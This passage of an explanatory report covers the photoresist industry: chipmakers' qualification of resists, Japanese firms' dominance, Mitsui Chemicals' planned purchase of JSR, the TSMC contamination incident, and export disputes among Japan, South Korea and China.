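Even that would require the top three suppliers to have equal shares. If the second and third had 25% and 20%, the top three would hold about 74%. The claim might be true by value, or for an earlier year when one company had a much larger share. For EUV shipments in 2025, "about 90%" could only be the combined share of more than three companies.

The headline of Tamiya's article makes a similar mistake by linking TOK's 25% share to EUV photoresists, when the text gives 25% as the company's share of all photoresists. TOK's EUV share was already above 25% in 2024, according to Fuji Chimera's figures.

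### Mitsui Chemicals' purchase of JSR

JSR is about to change owners for the second time in a few years. Japan Investment Corp. (JIC), a state-backed fund, took it private in 2024 so that JSR could make long-term investments regardless of short-term results. JSR has since sold its diagnostics and bioprocess materials businesses and bought a maker of high-purity chemicals.

Several companies wanted to buy JSR. The Japan Times reported that Resonac, a Japanese supplier of other chip materials, was studying a deal in early 2025 because it had no lithography business of its own. JIC chose Mitsui Chemicals, which signed an agreement on 9 November 2026 to acquire JSR for ¥1.84 trillion, including ¥1.392 trillion for the shares and an expected ¥448 billion of debt and similar obligations.

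Mitsui expects to complete the purchase between October 2027 and March 2028. It first needs approval from competition and foreign-investment authorities, and it has warned that it cannot predict exactly how long they will take.

Mitsui is not one of the five large resist makers, so the deal would not combine two large resist shares. Its main chip products include pellicles (thin covers that keep dust off photomasks) and a tape used in later processing steps. It claims first place worldwide in both. Mitsui hopes to sell JSR's resists together with these products and to add about ¥40 billion a year to profit by fiscal 2035, half from extra sales and half from lower costs.

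日本時事新聞 reports that Mitsui will finance the purchase with ¥1.64 trillion in bank loans and ¥200 billion from the Development Bank of Japan. Mitsui expects its net debt to exceed four times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation for a time. It plans to bring that ratio below three after five years and to avoid large acquisitions until then. It has set aside ¥200 billion a year for growth investment across the group, but JSR's resist plants will have to compete with Mitsui's other businesses for that money.

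## Why do Japanese firms dominate advanced resists, and how does a chipmaker qualify one?

A chipmaker tests and approves a resist before using it in production. Each approval covers resist made at a particular plant for a particular production step. This process, called qualification, can take years, and a chipmaker has little reason to repeat it while its existing resist works. Japanese firms built up their resist business when Japan was the leading producer of memory chips, and qualification has helped them keep their lead now that most advanced chip factories are elsewhere.

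### From first sample to approval

Chipmakers do not publish their full qualification procedures, and the details vary, but the usual order is as follows.

The chipmaker sets requirements for one layer, including pattern size, light dose, acceptable roughness and defects, and the etching the resist film must withstand. Resist makers then send samples. TOK describes a repeated cycle of evaluating a sample, analysing the results and adjusting the recipe. Its factory staff join at the sample stage because TOK must later make the same material in large, consistent batches.

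The first samples go onto test wafers. A scanner prints the same pattern at many combinations of dose and focus, and engineers measure where it comes out correctly. One result is the exposure latitude:

exposure latitude = (highest usable dose − lowest usable dose) / best dose

Suppose a 16 nm line stays within 10% of its intended width at doses from 27.5 to 32.5 mJ/cm², and the best dose is 30. The latitude is 5/30, or about 17%. A resist with a latitude of 3% might print a better line at the best dose but fail whenever the dose drifted slightly. The supplier would then change the polymer, acid generator or quencher and try again.

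Promising samples move on to etching tests and defect inspection, then to pilot wafers carrying real circuits. Engineers can process part of a batch with the old resist and part with the new one, and compare the yield, which is the proportion of working chips. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. If a new resist adds 0.02 fatal defects per square centimetre, the chipmaker loses about 2% of 1 cm² chips but about 15% of 8 cm² chips, the size of some large processors. Yield also varies from wafer to wafer for other reasons, so confirming a small difference takes many wafers. The chipmaker then runs finished chips under heat and high voltage, because a badly formed pattern may work at first and fail later.

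Approval covers the supplier's plant and raw materials as well as the recipe. The supplier normally has to tell the customer before it changes an ingredient, a filter or a production site, and significant changes require new tests. A new resist plant therefore cannot take over orders from an old one without going through this process.

A lower price rarely justifies the work of qualifying a new resist. Digital Today, a Korean technology publication, puts the average price of EUV resist at about $1,800 a gallon. At 2 millilitres per wafer, one coat would cost about $1. Even if the real price were ten times higher, a 20% discount would save about $2 per coat, while losing 0.1% of the chips on a $10,000 wafer would cost $10.

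The chipmaker has also adjusted its masks, baking and etching to suit the existing resist. Murashige describes a psychological barrier too, with chipmakers preferring to keep using familiar resists.

### Access to EUV scanners

Resist makers can do much of the early testing themselves, and TOK has pilot lines similar to its customers' equipment. EUV exposure is harder to arrange. Murashige considers it unrealistic for one materials company to own every machine it needs, including EUV scanners. Some resist makers also lack the expertise to run them.

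In 2023, Japanese firms were sending their newest resists by air to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and imec in Belgium. Imec has its own clean rooms and brings together researchers from competing chipmakers, so a supplier can test a resist there before a customer tries it on a production machine.

Because of this dependence, each round of tests involves shipping and waiting for scanner time, and the scanner's owner learns how the resist performs. Murashige noted that Japanese firms could not keep all knowledge of their progress within Japan, and hoped that EUV scanners planned by the chipmakers Rapidus and Micron would let them test at home.

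### Dongjin Semichem's EUV resist at Samsung

The South Korean chemical company Dongjin Semichem is a rare public example of how long qualification takes. It already made KrF and ArF resists when Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, and it then accelerated its EUV work. According to ETNews' *Samsung Hwaseong plant passed final approval*, Dongjin developed the resist using its own ArF scanner and imec's EUV equipment, tested it on Samsung's EUV line at Hwaseong, and passed the final qualification in December 2021.

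Dongjin took about two years to develop and qualify its resist, which an industry source called difficult to achieve. Samsung was an unusually helpful customer because it wanted another supplier and gave Dongjin access to its scanners. A company without that support would probably need longer, while a small change to an approved resist should take less time.

Samsung declined to discuss the reported approval at the time, and a Dongjin official said the company could not confirm it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dongjin Semichem Rewrites Record High*. The approval became more credible when Jang (2023) reported, in *Dongjin Semichem developing inorganic, dry EUV photoresists*, that Dongjin had launched an EUV resist in 2022 and was supplying it for DRAM production.

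Dongjin also kept reformulating its resist, cutting the required dose from 80 mJ/cm² in 2020 to between 40 and 50 because customers wanted to process more wafers on each scanner, according to The Elec's *RLS trade-off to remain a challenge* (2023). If absorption stays the same, the relative variation in the photon count is about a third higher at 45 mJ/cm² than at 80 (√(80/45) ≈ 1.33), so Dongjin had to limit roughness in other ways.

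### TSMC's contaminated batch

Even an established supplier can deliver a bad batch of photoresist. On 19 January 2019, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC discovered a problem with wafers at its Fab 14B, only when yields on its 12 and 16 nm lines departed from normal. The company found that abnormal treatment of one component had created a foreign polymer in a batch of photoresist (TSMC, 2019).

Ten days after the discovery, TSMC still expected to meet its revenue forecast, according to 凌 (2019) in *TSMC: substandard chemical incident won't affect 1Q19 revenue guidance*. On 15 February the company announced that it would scrap more wafers than first estimated and that the incident would cut first-quarter revenue by about $550 million.

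Most of that sum was delayed revenue. TSMC expected to replace the wafers in the second quarter and recover about the same amount. The lasting loss, which TSMC recorded in its 2019 accounts, was NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million at the time.

According to AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*, TSMC never confirmed press reports that between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers were ruined. If 20,000 were ruined and each received 2 millilitres of the bad resist, the factory would have used only 40 litres of it, and the damage would come to nearly $3 million per litre.

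TSMC responded by tightening its checks on incoming materials and increasing wafer inspection during production. It did not name the supplier or the type of resist, so the incident cannot be used to compare Japanese resist makers with their competitors.

### How Japanese firms gained their lead

The best-documented cause of Japanese firms' dominance is the growth of Japan's own chip industry in the 1970s and 1980s. An early start explains less, since Kodak was earlier. According to Murashige, Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s, and TOK began work on them only in 1962, followed by JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical.

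Japanese chipmakers licensed American technology from the 1960s, while their government prevented leading American chip firms from investing directly in Japan. According to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, Japanese firms' share of the DRAM market then rose from less than 30% in 1978 to nearly 75% in 1986. They concentrated on manufacturing methods and yield, which require consistent materials.

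Japanese resist makers thus had large, demanding customers nearby. This probably helped them, but it cannot explain why they stayed ahead after the memory business moved abroad. By 2014, two Korean companies and one American company made more than 90% of the world's DRAM.

The move to KrF light in the 1990s required a new resist chemistry, which gave resist makers another chance to gain market share. TOK launched its main KrF resist during this change, but the timing alone does not show how much share Japanese firms gained.

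Japanese resist makers also benefit from specialised suppliers of polymers and acid generators. According to Murashige, long-standing trust between the resist makers and these suppliers reduces the risks of chemical synthesis. A newcomer would have to persuade a supplier to reserve equipment for an ingredient with no proven customer.

TOK also emphasises purity, and says impurities in its leading products have fallen from 1 part per million in the 1970s to 1 part per trillion or less. At 1 part per trillion, a gram of resist would still contain about 10 billion iron atoms if iron were the only impurity. The reduction demonstrates technical skill, but TOK gives no comparable figures for its competitors, so it doesn't show whether TOK's products are purer than theirs.

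TOK followed chip production abroad, opening its first overseas base, in the United States, in 1987. With a Korean company set up in 2012, it began placing development, manufacturing and sales staff close to foreign customers. It now has similar operations in Taiwan and the United States. Sales outside Japan made up less than 40% of the total in the year to March 2000 and 85% in 2025.

TOK credits these local teams with faster responses. Supplier awards from Intel in 1996 and TSMC in 2024 are some independent evidence for this, but they do not measure the local teams' effect. TOK's president, Taneichi, acknowledges that staff abroad who wait for instructions from Japan cannot always meet the needs of customers that are expanding into several countries.

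Competition within Japan probably helped too. Murashige argues that rivalry pushed the firms to improve their technology, and warns that mergers could weaken this pressure. In *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market*, UBS said foreign companies had invested relatively little and expected Japan's technical lead to last until at least 2030.

A large chemical company could match the ¥15.6 billion (roughly $100 million) that TOK spent on research and development in 2025, so money alone does not seem to be the barrier. The test results and customer relationships that an approved supplier accumulates would be harder to match. TOK's head of sales, Doi, says customers give the market leader more feedback and often use its current resist as the baseline for the next generation. TOK has an interest in presenting its lead this way, but high switching costs make the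 account plausible.

### Japan's 2019 export rules and South Korea's response

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced that it would require a licence for each shipment of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride or fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Japan cited security concerns, while analysts traced the decision to a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work during Japanese colonial rule. Earlier that year, South Korea had bought 91.9% of its imported photoresist from Japan, according to trade association figures in Zafar's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*.

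Goodman and colleagues report that industry sources feared licences could take three months or more, but Japan approved some resist shipments in August. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found a large fall in Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea but not in its photoresist exports. This may be partly because the rules mattered most for EUV resists, which make up a small part of the total quantity.

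South Korean firms nevertheless tried to reduce their dependence on Japan. Dongjin, a domestic supplier, was already providing KrF and ArF resists to Samsung and SK hynix. In 2021 it opened a plant that could make 32,000 gallons (about 120,000 litres) of resist a month, according to ETNews. Its EUV resist then gave at least one customer an alternative for some DRAM layers.

Progress at the leading edge has been slower. Digital Today reported in 2026 that South Korea made more of its own general-purpose materials than in 2019, but that its dependence on Japan for the most advanced processes was rising again. Industry sources told the publication that Korean materials were still aimed at less demanding EUV layers. In November 2025, Dongjin still described EUV materials as a development priority, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dongjin Semichem Photoresist Newly Selected as World-Class Product*.

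### China's progress by resist type

TOK considers the rise of Chinese resist makers its biggest current risk. It says they are steadily gaining share in g-line and i-line resists, while Japanese firms still have the advantage in KrF and ArF. This admission goes against TOK's interest, so it is more convincing than a claim about its own strengths. The immediate threat is limited, because losing half of its g-line and i-line business would cost TOK less than 5% of its total sales.

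The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (2026), in *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」*, gives estimates of how much of its own resist China makes. They come from an opinion article and are rough at best:

| Resist | China's estimated self-supply |
|---|---|
| g/i-line, all uses | over 60% |
| g/i-line, more demanding 300 mm production | 20–25% |
| KrF | under 5% |

China's position in ArF and EUV resists depends partly on access to scanners. Chinese chipmakers have ArF scanners and can help local suppliers test their resists. They have used multiple ArF exposures to make 7 nm chips, so they have a strong reason to want a domestic ArF resist. Export controls prevent them from buying EUV scanners, so Chinese resist makers lack both the equipment and the customers they need to develop a production-ready EUV resist.

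愛傳媒 also reports that some local governments subsidise purchases of Chinese resist by at least 10%. The earlier calculation suggests that this discount is small compared with the possible loss of yield. The article also describes pressure on chipmakers to use more domestic materials, and this may have more effect than the subsidy.

### Trade disputes in 2025 and 2026

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025 after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that the Japanese military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026, posts on Chinese social media claimed that TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm had stopped accepting resist orders from China. None of the four confirmed this.

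A complete halt to Japanese photoresist exports to China is very unlikely. China imported 21,100 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, according to customs data cited by 愛傳媒. TOK reported in August that its sales to China were still growing each year.

These totals could still hide a fall in advanced resists. 愛傳媒 claims that new ArF orders had almost stopped and that Japan had placed ArF and EUV resists under case-by-case licensing in November 2025. But the same article says photoresist is not on Japan's export control lists, so its account of the ArF trade needs better evidence.

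Digital Today repeats another doubtful claim from the investment firm Tiger Brokers, that EUV resist prices rose more than 15% after Japan tightened controls on exports to China in April 2025. Without EUV scanners, China has almost no use for EUV resist, so it is unclear why restricting sales there would raise the price.

Under a confirmed trade measure, China began requiring importers in September 2026 to pay deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to form thin films on chips. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, report that the measure applies to Shin-Etsu Chemical among others and is provisional while China investigates alleged dumping. It does not restrict photoresist, but it shows that the dispute has reached Japanese chip materials.

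### Market share and supply risk

A supplier's market share is a poor guide to how much harm losing that supplier would cause. Suppose a chip needs 60 coats of resist. Supplier A provides the resist for 20 coats, for which the chipmaker has approved alternatives, while Supplier B provides it for three that have no alternative. Losing A would force the chipmaker to find extra resist quickly, but it couldn't finish any chips without B.

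The length of the stoppage depends on stocks and on how quickly the chipmaker can qualify a replacement:

lost production time = time to qualify a replacement − time covered by stocks

A factory with two months of resist in stock and a six-month qualification would lose four months of production. Resist deteriorates in storage, so a chipmaker cannot protect itself by buying several years' supply.

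Losing even a minor input can be serious. The price of neon, a gas used in lithography lasers, rose by 600% after the conflict in Ukraine disrupted production in 2014, Goodman and colleagues report. They also judged that a prolonged dispute in 2019 would probably have cost Korean chipmakers much more than Japanese chemical suppliers. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, quoted a market analyst's warning that the dispute could reduce South Korea's economic output by as much as 2.6%. Resist shipments continued, so that estimate was never tested.

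Resist makers face the same risk with their own ingredients. Murashige notes that makers of fluorine-based materials rely on Chinese fluorite because of its cost and quality, although Mexico and South Africa also have large reserves. Ando, an outside director of TOK, warns that losing a single raw material could seriously affect the company. When TOK's directors discussed supply problems linked to Iran, Nakajima, another outside director, asked whether customers could keep their factories running, since they would not need TOK's resist if they ran out of something else.
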